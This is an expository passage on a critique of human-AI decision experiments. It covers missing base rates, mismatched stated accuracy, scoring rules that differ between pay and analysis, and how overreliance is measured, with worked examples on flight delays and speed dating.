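Researchers conclude from many of these experiments that people relied on an AI too much or too little. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, object that most of those experiments did not give participants enough information to work out how much they should rely on the AI.

In one example, people decide whether to book each of 20 flights. An AI predicts whether the flight will be late. People know that it is right 80% of the time, but they do not know how often flights are late because the instructions do not give that rate. Suppose the AI is equally accurate on late and punctual flights. If half of all flights are late, a flight predicted to be late has an 80% chance of being late. If only one flight in ten is late, the chance is about 31%. The best decision could differ between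 the two cases. The AI also shows its confidence, but the instructions do not make clear exactly what the number means.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies from the survey by Lai, Chen and colleagues. In 39 of them, people's decisions could be judged against a correct answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in those decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, three of them in only some conditions. Another four did not report enough detail to tell.

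A person can also make the best possible decision and still be wrong, but most researchers measure overreliance in a way that ignores this. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of a set of cases, and a person cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Accepting every answer is then the best policy, but it produces an overreliance rate of 100%. That rate correctly reflects that the person caught no errors, but it does not mean they reasoned badly.

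Hullman and colleagues also criticise what experimenters tell participants and how they score them. Among studies that gave enough information, the most common fault was that the AI's stated accuracy did not match its accuracy on the cases people saw. For example, Cabrera and colleagues told people that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on 73% of the cases. The comparison between the two groups with an AI is still fair because both heard the same figure. But people who believed that figure had good reason to accept more of the AI's answers than they should have.

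Only 7 of the 39 studies scored people in the same way for payment and for analysis. In the speed-dating experiments, for example, Ahn and colleagues paid people according to squared error but used absolute error as their main measure. If the real chance of a second date is 70%, someone who says 70% has an average absolute error of 0.42, while someone who says 100% has an average of 0.30. On squared error, the first person does better, with an average of 0.21 against 0.30. Overshooting the AI's prediction could therefore count as an improvement in the analysis while reducing the participant's pay. Ahn and colleagues repeated their analysis with squared error as a check.

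Outcome feedback is one way to supply the missing information, because it lets people learn how often flights are late and how often the AI is right. But people learn little from each case, so Hullman and colleagues recommend using many more cases when feedback is the only source of this information.

One reply to the objection is that real users often know no more than the participants did. A hospital may give its doctors an AI system without saying how accurate it is on patients like theirs, and an experiment that withholds the same information may predict fairly well what those doctors will do. Hullman and colleagues accept that such experiments can be informative. If researchers randomly assign people to see an explanation or not, and one group is more accurate, the explanation caused the difference. But the researchers cannot conclude that people in either group made poor use of what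 they knew.
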